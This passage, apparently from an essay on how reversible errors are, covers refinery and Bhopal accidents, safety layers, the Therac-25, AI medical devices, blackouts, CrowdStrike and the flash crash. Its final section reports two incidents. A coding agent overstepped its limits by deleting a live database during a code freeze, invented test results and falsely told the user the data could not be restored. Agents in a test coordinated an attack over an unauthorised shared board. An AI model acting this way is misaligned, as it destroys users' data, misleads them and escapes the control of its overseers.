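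According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, new industry guidance after the explosion banned light wooden trailers from hazardous areas and limited working hours, because some workers had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. By March 2025, only one of the agency's 26 recommendations was still open. It would require companies to review the safety effects of budget and staff cuts.

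### Bhopal

The pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, about a ton of water got into a tank holding forty tons of the chemical. How it got in is disputed, and the plant's owner, Union Carbide, blamed sabotage.

Three safeguards that should have limited the Bhopal disaster were not working, according to Broughton (2005), *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. Staff had drained the refrigeration unit that cooled the tank and used the coolant elsewhere. They had turned off the scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, three weeks earlier. The flare had been out of action for three months. According to Smithsonian Magazine, people at the plant also reacted slowly to the siren because it sounded the same as the drills they heard about 20 times a week.

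*Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* estimates that about 40 tons of gas escaped over 90 minutes. The gas drifted over neighbourhoods where people were sleeping. Roughly 3,800 people died almost at once, more than 90 times as many as in all of Layne's robot accidents. SHP, a British safety magazine, gives an official toll of 5,295 and a campaigners' estimate of more than 25,000 deaths over the years. More than half a million people were exposed.

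The Bhopal leak may also have harmed people who were not yet born. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* (McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2023) compared men born near Bhopal in 1985, who had been in the womb during the leak, with older and younger men and with men from farther away. Those exposed in the womb had about two years less schooling and were more likely to have a disability that kept them from working. They also reported cancer eight times as often, but this figure is uncertain because only 17 of the 7,031 men in the sample had cancer.

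No control error could have released forty tons of gas at Bhopal if the plant had stored less. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering organisation whose ranking the Chemical Safety Board cites, puts smaller stocks of dangerous material among the most reliable safeguards. They work even if every sensor, computer and operator fails. The Bhopal plant was running at a quarter of its production capacity, so it might have managed with a smaller stock. Plant owners can often lower the maximum harm this way, whereas carmakers cannot do much about the speed and weight of a car.

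### Independent layers of protection

Where a plant does need a large stock, engineers place several safeguards between a control error and an accident. Suppose the control system makes a dangerous error once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and one time in ten the operators fail to respond correctly. If they do fail, an automatic shutdown system takes over, which fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is

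0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. None of the three parts is especially reliable, and the low rate comes from multiplying them.

This multiplication assumes that the protections fail independently. A single AI fault could disable them all if the same software controls the level, filters the alarms and supplies the reading for the shutdown system. If its estimate of the level were wrong, the software would keep the pump running and suppress the alarm as a nuisance, and the shutdown system would receive no signal to act.

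If a control error disables both the alarm and the shutdown system in a fraction *c* of cases, the accident rate becomes

0.1 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1 × 0.01).

| What the control error does to the other layers | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Leaves both working independently | 10,000 years |
| Always disables the alarm, but not the shutdown | 1,000 years |
| Disables both, one time in 100 | 910 years |
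| Disables both, one time in ten | 99 years |
| Always disables both | 10 years |

If the accident could kill 50 people, only the plant in the top row would meet the British criterion that such accidents should happen less often than once in 5,000 years. Even a fault that disables both layers in one case in a hundred makes accidents eleven times as frequent.

A better controller does not easily make up for this. If AI reduced control errors from one in ten years to one in a hundred, but each remaining error also disabled the alarm, the plant would be back at one accident in 10,000 years. If each error disabled both layers, the plant would have one accident in a hundred years.

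Safety layers can also lose their independence without any software. At Texas City, the gauge, the alarm and the sight glass were separate devices, but all depended on the same neglected maintenance. At Bhopal, the plant was losing money and its owner was trying to sell it, which probably helps explain why nobody restored the safeguards. The Chemical Safety Board recommends extra instruments and a shutdown system separate from the normal controls for columns where overfilling could have severe consequences.

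AI could serve as an additional layer of protection if it had its own data. At Texas City, a program that compared the liquid going in with the liquid coming out would have shown that the column was filling, whatever the gauge indicated. The operator's screen could have done this simple subtraction, but it showed the flow out of the unit without the flow in. AI may be more useful for detecting subtler conflicts among hundreds of sensors. Operators should then receive its advice in addition to the original alarm.

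### Scrapped batches, halted lines and recalls

Most industrial errors do far less damage. When a distillation column drifts off target, it usually produces a batch that does not meet the specification. The company loses fuel, labour and time, but can sometimes reprocess the liquid. A false alarm from an AI inspection camera may halt a production line until somebody checks the part. These losses can be expensive, but money can cover them, and engineers can correct the system within days.

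A missed defect is harder to contain because it leaves the factory. Suppose a plant makes 20,000 parts a day, of which 20 are defective, and its AI inspection normally misses one of those 20. After somebody changes the lighting, it misses ten. If the company notices a month later, it will have shipped 600,000 parts, about 300 of them defective. Without records that narrow the search, it may have to recall all 600,000. Checking a small random sample by hand every day would cost little and could reveal the problem sooner.

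The severity then depends on the product rather than the factory. A badly printed label harms nobody, but a defective brake part can kill. Takata's airbag inflators, which had nothing to do with AI, could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. They killed more than 25 people in the United States, where about 67 million of them were recalled. A production error can kill people who have never been near the plant, and a recall prevents further deaths only if owners bring in their cars.

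### Current rules

A new edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation around it. The standard requires manufacturers and installers to assess the risks and provide emergency stops, safeguards that keep people out of danger, and safe ways to work inside the robot's fenced area. The new edition defines more exactly how reliable the safety functions must be, and includes requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that share a workspace with people. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

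ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, offers guidance and sets no requirements. It classifies AI by role, in addition to the three technology classes that the draft of IEC 61508 borrows from it. AI may carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, influence one indirectly, or be separated well enough that it cannot interfere with one. An AI controller for a distillation column should ideally be in the last group, with an independent shutdown system, though it could still make the error that the shutdown system has to catch.

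The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is binding law, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need assessment by an outside body. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these categories include a neural network that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

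In July 2026, the European Union changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act. Machine makers would otherwise have had to follow two sets of technical rules for the same AI. The European Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the new rules apply, the regulation's general health and safety requirements cover machines with AI.

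These European rules mainly concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a camera that stops a robot when somebody comes near. An AI controller that only regulates a column may fall outside them, even though its errors determine how often the shutdown system is needed. The plant's own hazard analysis then has to establish whether a single fault in such a system could also disable the alarm or the shutdown.

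## Medical devices and diagnosis

Medical errors can be harder to detect and investigate than an industrial accident such as a refinery explosion. An error usually harms one patient, who was often ill already, and the harm may not appear for months. If software misses a small tumour, the patient goes home reassured. When a doctor finds the cancer two years later, nobody may think to check the old scan, and a radiologist might have missed the tumour too. A small rise in the error rate can therefore kill many people without any single event that looks like an accident.

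### The Therac-25

Doctors and manufacturers can miss a pattern even when the injuries are severe. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died of the effects, including one who already had terminal cancer. The machine's software did not use AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files.

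The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required about a hundred times as much beam current, because the equipment that shaped them absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on without the X-ray equipment in place, the patient received an enormous dose. Older machines had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of them with software checks. AECL's 1983 fault tree left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

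Investigators found two separate software faults. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software was already setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds, and it missed part of the correction. It moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam settings for X-rays. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed too low a dose and an unexplained "Malfunction 54". The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second overdose. He died five months later.

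The second fault, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, involved a counter that the software increased by one on every pass through a setup routine. The software skipped a check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In January 1987 an operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

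An older model, the Therac-20, also contained the Tyler bug. Leveson and Turner report that students at the University of Chicago who made unusual typing errors kept blowing the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. Independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the same error that killed patients in Texas was only a nuisance.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stayed in routine use for 20 months after the first overdose, largely because each hospital thought its case was the only one. When a woman treated at a hospital in Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but the wires did not match the stripes. AECL, the manufacturer, wrote that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25". The hospital, which had also read AECL's claim that recent changes had made the machine at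 least 100,000 times safer, recorded the cause as unknown. According to the physicist at a cancer centre in Tyler, AECL staff told him after the first accident there that they knew of no other overdoses. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

This time the physicist and the operator reproduced the fault by typing fast enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it under interim instructions. The FDA did not have AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until February 1987, after the sixth overdose. That advice stood until August. AECL's remedy included a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

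Leveson's *Medical Devices* criticises the engineers' habit of looking only for broken hardware. The law made matters worse because it did not require American hospitals to report injuries from medical devices until Congress changed it in 1990. In 1989, government auditors told Congress that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in hospitals.

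### An AI navigation system for sinus surgery

The FDA now receives many more reports of device problems, but they seldom establish a cause. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, counts seven reported malfunctions and one reported injury in the roughly three years before the change. In the four years after it, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, with at least ten people injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed an instrument in the wrong place.

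Two patients are suing Acclarent over strokes they suffered after the same surgeon, using TruDi, allegedly damaged a carotid artery in each of them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436*, the first operation took place on 23 June 2022, eight months after Acclarent's announcement. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80 percent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and Acclarent denies them. Acclarent's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries.

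Reports came in about nine times as often after the change, but the risk per operation may have risen less, because surgeons may have used the system more and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event. It is also unclear whether the AI helped locate the instruments. Acclarent says it identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points, so a fault in ordinary tracking software could make an instrument appear in the wrong place.

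The one official finding about the software is in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), which records that one version displayed the tip of a particular scraping instrument in the wrong place. The stated cause is a change in software design, and AI is not mentioned. The recall covered 141 systems, and the remedy was a new software version. The recall confirms that TruDi could make the kind of error the patients allege. However, both lawsuits concern operations to widen the sinuses, typically with a balloon, and the recall does not link these operations to the scraping instrument.

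The FDA put the TruDi recall in Class II, which covers harm that is temporary or medically reversible, and also serious harm that is unlikely. The TruDi notice warned of damage to the base of the skull and to eyesight, which may be permanent, so the FDA must have based the classification at least partly on low probability. The FDA had also put the first Therac-25 recall in Class II, in 1985, and some patients treated after that recall died.

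### How often AI devices are recalled

Three studies matched the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices with its recall records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covered the shortest period. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at how soon recalls came. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also used safety notices from 18 European countries.

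| | Lin and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 691, up to July 2023 | 950, listed by November 2024 | 903, up to August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 40 (5.8%) | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | Not studied | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Most common problem | Software, in 85 of 113 recalls | Wrong diagnosis or measurement, in 109 of 182 recalls | Use other than as intended, reported for 12 of the recalled devices |

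The share of recalls in the first year was about twice that for all devices cleared through the same route. That route lets a manufacturer rely on similarity to an older product instead of testing on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren's data, 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. Adjusting for other features of the devices removed most of this difference, so I would treat the link as likely but not settled.

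Many of these recalls had little to do with AI. Lin's list includes a weak battery, a probe handle that could crack, and grease that left marks on head scans. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of software-only devices. Other problems, such as flipped images or software that opened another patient's scan, could easily have led to a wrong treatment.

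*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the last decade had serious recalls. Recall rates of 5 or 6 percent are much lower, but the comparison is of little use for judging AI because the FDA puts nearly all AI devices in its moderate-risk class.

The list has also grown since the studies were done. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,524 entries, about 600 more than in Ren's sample, with the latest decision dated 30 March 2026. None of the figures cover the chatbots that patients consult about their symptoms. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the FDA had apparently not yet authorised any device based on generative AI.

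Reports of injuries are even harder to interpret than recalls. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. Some reports are disputed and may be wrong. Tuoi Tre News describes 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, of which the company accepted only one. Other harm is never reported. Users notice and report a frozen screen, but they may not recognise a missed tumour as a device failure, because it looks the same as one missed by a person. To find out whether a device misses more than doctors do, researchers have to follow its patients and a comparison group.

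### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, AI decided whether each mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

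| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over about 2 cm, or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The radiologists who used AI found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the gain was larger in women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see (71.1 percent against 60 percent). Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

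The rates also imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is 76 more, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, a later screening would probably have found most of the additional cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding one of those is an error that no later test can correct, because after a surgeon has removed the cancer, nobody can tell that it would have been harmless.

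An ordinary false alarm is much easier to correct. About 790 women in each group had one, and another scan or a biopsy would normally have cleared them within weeks. The wait can be frightening, but in most cases it causes no lasting harm.

A woman with a missed cancer may wait much longer, because Sweden invites most women only every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Whether the next test comes in time depends on how fast the tumour grows. If its volume doubles every *D* months, its diameter after *t* months is

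*d* × 2^(*t*/3*D*),

where *d* is the diameter at the start. An 8-millimetre tumour that doubles in volume once a year would measure 13 millimetres after two years, and surgeons could often still cure it. One that doubles every four months would measure 32 millimetres, and by then it might have spread. The same missed detection costs the first patient little and may cost the second her life. Screening tools should therefore be judged partly by which cancers they miss.

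### How 500 missed cases can go unnoticed

Suppose one million patients take a test for a serious disease, and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, have it. Doctors miss 15 percent of these cases. An AI tool that replaces the doctors misses 20 percent, so 500 more patients are wrongly told they don't have the disease. If the delayed diagnosis kills one in five of them, 100 more people die, over six times as many as in the Texas City explosion.

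If a hospital tested 2,000 of these patients, 20 would have the disease, and it would expect to miss four of them instead of three. That difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 900 patients with the disease in each of two groups, or 90,000 patients per group. They would also have to wait until they knew who had really been ill.

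The tool could look like an improvement. Suppose doctors raise a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy patients and the tool does so for 4 percent. The tool then raises 9,900 fewer false alarms, and its overall accuracy is 95.8 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for the doctors. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose the tool, even though more patients would die as a result.

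A second opinion may not help if the other hospital uses the same software, because both copies can miss the same kind of tumour. Once the flaw is found, the manufacturer can correct every copy, as carmakers do. Hospitals can also run the new version on stored scans and call patients back, which might save those whose disease is still curable, but correcting the software that caused a radiotherapy overdose does not undo the injury.

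### Withholding a tool that works better

The same arithmetic applies when hospitals don't use a tool that is better than current practice. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found 6.7 percentage points more of the cancers. Among 10,000 women with breast cancer, it would find the cancer in 670 more of them. If hospitals don't use AI, the women whose cancers are missed as a result are as hard to identify as the 500 in the previous example, and they have nobody to sue because no device failed.

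The number of lives at stake is less certain, partly because the published results do not include deaths. Per million women, the trial's rates imply about 1,400 more cancers found at screening but only about 210 fewer interval cancers, and the true reduction in interval cancers could be zero. The results apply to one way of using AI, with radiologists still reading every image, in a country with an organised screening programme. Even so, a similar programme would have weak safety grounds for refusing this tool, because the AI group did at least about as well on every main measure and the radiologists had less work.

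Few other devices have evidence this good. Of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues examined, six had reported data from randomised trials and three had reported results for patients, such as survival. For most of the rest, regulators cannot tell from the public summaries whether approving or refusing a device would lead to more deaths.

Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. This would let patients benefit from a promising tool while keeping its deployment reversible. It would work only if the manufacturer had to follow patients with negative results as well as those the device flagged, because the missed cases are among the negative results. The FDA would also need staff to check the data, but about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main review units left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

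## Power grids, markets and computer networks

In a power grid, a stock market or a computer network, an error in one place can change conditions hundreds of kilometres away within seconds, because each part reacts to the others. The harm then depends less on the original error than on how the parts are connected.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties that make a system prone to them. A system is *complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff have time to fix a problem such as a mix-up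 over exam rooms. A power grid is both complex and tightly coupled. A disturbance in Atlanta can show up in measurements in Albany, more than 1,000 kilometres away (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

Perrow thought a major accident was almost inevitable in some systems of this kind, whatever safety measures people take, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US patient-safety website's summary of his book. Backups can even add to the risk, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

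Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but seldom have serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, backup staff and equipment, close study of small mistakes, and rules that let junior people stop an operation. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan's summary of their view that well-run organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties".

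Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) on the US nuclear forces. They had strict discipline, plenty of money and no accidental war, so they should have provided evidence against Perrow if he was too pessimistic. Sagan found a long series of near misses. In January 1968, for example, a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers over Thule so that, if the radar went silent, a crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. If the aircraft had hit the radar, NORAD would have lost contact with both at once, much as in a real attack. Sagan also found that officers sometimes hid or explained away their mistakes, which made it harder to learn from them.

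Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. The evidence is somewhat weaker than his conclusion implies, because a well-run organisation would also have near misses and would catch them. Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow gave no rate for "inevitable" accidents, so no number of years without an accident can count against his claim, and the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. Because Perrow considered severity as well as likelihood, he recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but keeping and improving systems such as airlines and chemical plants, whose accidents are smaller.

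### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | A generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 14:54 | The backup server for the alarms fails too |
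| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three high-voltage lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 16:06 | A fourth line, Sammis-Star, disconnects and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | The cascade is almost over |

According to IT World Canada, the alarm program gave FirstEnergy's operators visible and audible signals of trouble on their lines. It ran in a control system that had four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two processes tried to change the same data at the same moment, and the program went into an endless loop. Its work then passed to a backup server, but the stalled program was transferred too, and the backup also failed. The backup was not independent, just as a chemical plant's shutdown system is not independent if it relies on the same faulty gauge as the controller.

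This was a missed detection that nobody could see, because the operators' screens looked the same with a failed alarm as they did on a quiet afternoon. Neighbouring utilities phoned to ask about lines that seemed to have failed, but the operators mostly trusted their screens. The organisation that oversaw the region had a program that might have revealed the problem, but an analyst had stopped its automatic runs to fix an error and then forgotten to switch them back on.

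Power lines fail in sequence because when one disconnects, its electricity immediately flows through the others. Suppose four identical lines can each carry 100 units and each carries 70. If one disconnects, the other three carry about 93 each, which is safe. If a second disconnects, the last two would have to carry 140 each, so they overheat or their automatic switches disconnect them, and the whole area loses power. An operator who cut 80 units of demand in time would keep the other 200 units supplied.

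For most of the afternoon, FirstEnergy could still have cut power to some customers on purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The task force estimated that a cut of 1,500 megawatts was needed, about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost in the cascade. But the operators would have had to black out a large part of a city deliberately, and they did not know anything was wrong. After the Sammis-Star line disconnected, there was no time for a human decision.

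NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. It blames people and organisations for decisions they could have made differently, such as FirstEnergy's neglect of tree trimming. This supports the Berkeley view, since careful management could have removed every individual cause. Perrow could answer that nobody had predicted how a tree, a software bug and a forgotten switch would combine. Both points are right, but they lead to different precautions. Trimming trees prevents a blackout like this one, while having spare capacity and being willing to cut demand early also help against combinations nobody has thought of.

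### Deaths during a blackout

The switches that disconnected the lines and power stations also protected them from damage, so engineers could restart most of the grid within days. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Although the equipment could shut down safely, losing power was unsafe for many of the people who depended on it.

In New York City, the outage stopped lifts and the pumps that supply water to buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* mentions 800 rescues from lifts. Refrigerators and electric medical equipment stopped too.

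The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that New York had about 90 more deaths during the outage than would otherwise have been expected, most of them from disease. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that accidental deaths rose by about 122 percent and other deaths by 25 percent, with the largest increase among people aged 65 to 74. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that the risk of death stayed higher for the rest of the month. If New York's excess death rate had applied to the whole affected population, the blackout would have killed about 560 people. That figure is only a rough guide, since most of the people affected did not live in tall buildings.

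Studies of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also suggest that more people died than usual, though the evidence is less certain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but the data were compatible with anything from 35 fewer deaths than usual to 330 more. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84, with 94 excess deaths (range 63 to 125). The study of the whole peninsula found about 160 deaths beyond the seven that officials had confirmed. An official count of direct victims can therefore miss most of the deaths.

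### The CrowdStrike update

Correlated failures can occur without the machines affecting each other, unlike a blackout, in which one failure causes the next. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers, and millions of them crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The disruption was greater than that share suggests because many of the affected computers were used to run hospitals, airlines and other large organisations.

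According to The Hacker News (2024), the main cause was that the update used 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the whole computer crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the crashed ones could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Many had encrypted disks, and CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) listed separate guides for unlocking them. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million working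 hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of the usual number of computers were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

A company can reverse a deployment quickly only if the faulty machines can still receive the correction. Tesla could change two million cars over the air because the cars still worked. CrowdStrike's update disabled the machines that needed to receive the repair. The company now releases such updates in stages.

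### Trades that exchanges cancelled

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), produced jointly by the two US market regulators, traces the crash to a fund that wanted to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The fund used a program set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of the price.

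This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them back and forth. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few people wanted to buy. Other firms' computers stopped trading because prices looked wrong, which left even fewer buyers. The fund's order was probably not the only cause. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over large fake orders placed that day, and he pleaded guilty to related offences in 2016.

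The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. In *The CME response states in part* (2010), the exchange's owner credits this pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, after which prices recovered. The pause interrupted the loop, even though five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a market has a safe state, because it can stop for a while without doing much harm.

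During the 2010 flash crash, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 percent away from pre-crash levels, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They could reverse these trades because a trade is at first only an entry in a record, and the rules at the time set a three-day delay before the shares and money were exchanged.

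The rules did not restore everyone's money. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 was just inside the limit and took the loss. Cancelling a trade can also hurt the other party. If a trader had bought a share cheaply and already resold it, cancelling the purchase would leave the trader owing a share they didn't have. The regulators found that some firms had stopped trading during the crash partly because they feared such cancellations, so a promise to undo bad trades can make a panic worse if traders don't know which trades will be cancelled. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* welcomed plans for clearer cancellation rules and for price limits that would prevent extreme trades.

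AI caused none of these three failures. The 2003 alarm program and the CrowdStrike update contained ordinary programming errors, and the fund's selling program followed a fixed rule. But an AI system with the same connections could set off the same kind of failure, and it could also do things its designers never wrote into a rule.

### AI agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent could change the app's live database, and it deleted the data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

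The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack found that Replit's instructions described a rollback function that also reversed database changes. Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and recovered the data, according to the software engineer Vanlightly. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

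The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to separate test databases from live ones and improve the rollback. Separation is a better safeguard than an instruction, just as a locked power switch protects a robot technician better than a sign asking people not to turn the machine on.

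A year later, in an incident much harder to contain, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In a post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used an unauthorised shared message board between 7 and 13 July. According to METR, they used it to coordinate an attack that lasted several days.

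Perrow's idea of complexity fits this case well because the designers had treated the agents as separate, but the agents interacted. Unlike the Windows computers that crashed in 2024, which had no influence on each other, the agents could pass on what they had learned, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' investigations.

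### What a backup can restore

A backup makes deletion reversible if it is recent, works when somebody needs it, and is out of reach of whatever deleted the original. A company that copies its database every night loses half a day's work on average if the database fails at a random time, while hourly copies reduce the average loss to half an hour. If an agent can delete both the database and its backups, a single failure can destroy both. Wrong entries are harder to recover from than missing ones because the company may replace its last correct copy with a corrupted one before anybody notices the errors.

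Backups can't undo a leak, because the harm comes from the copies that other people now hold. Nobody can find every copy or prove that a thief has deleted the last one. Sometimes the owner can make the stolen information useless by changing a password or cancelling a bank card. But a patient can't change a medical history, and an intelligence service can't make an informant's name secret again. Permission to read data can therefore be as dangerous as permission to delete it.

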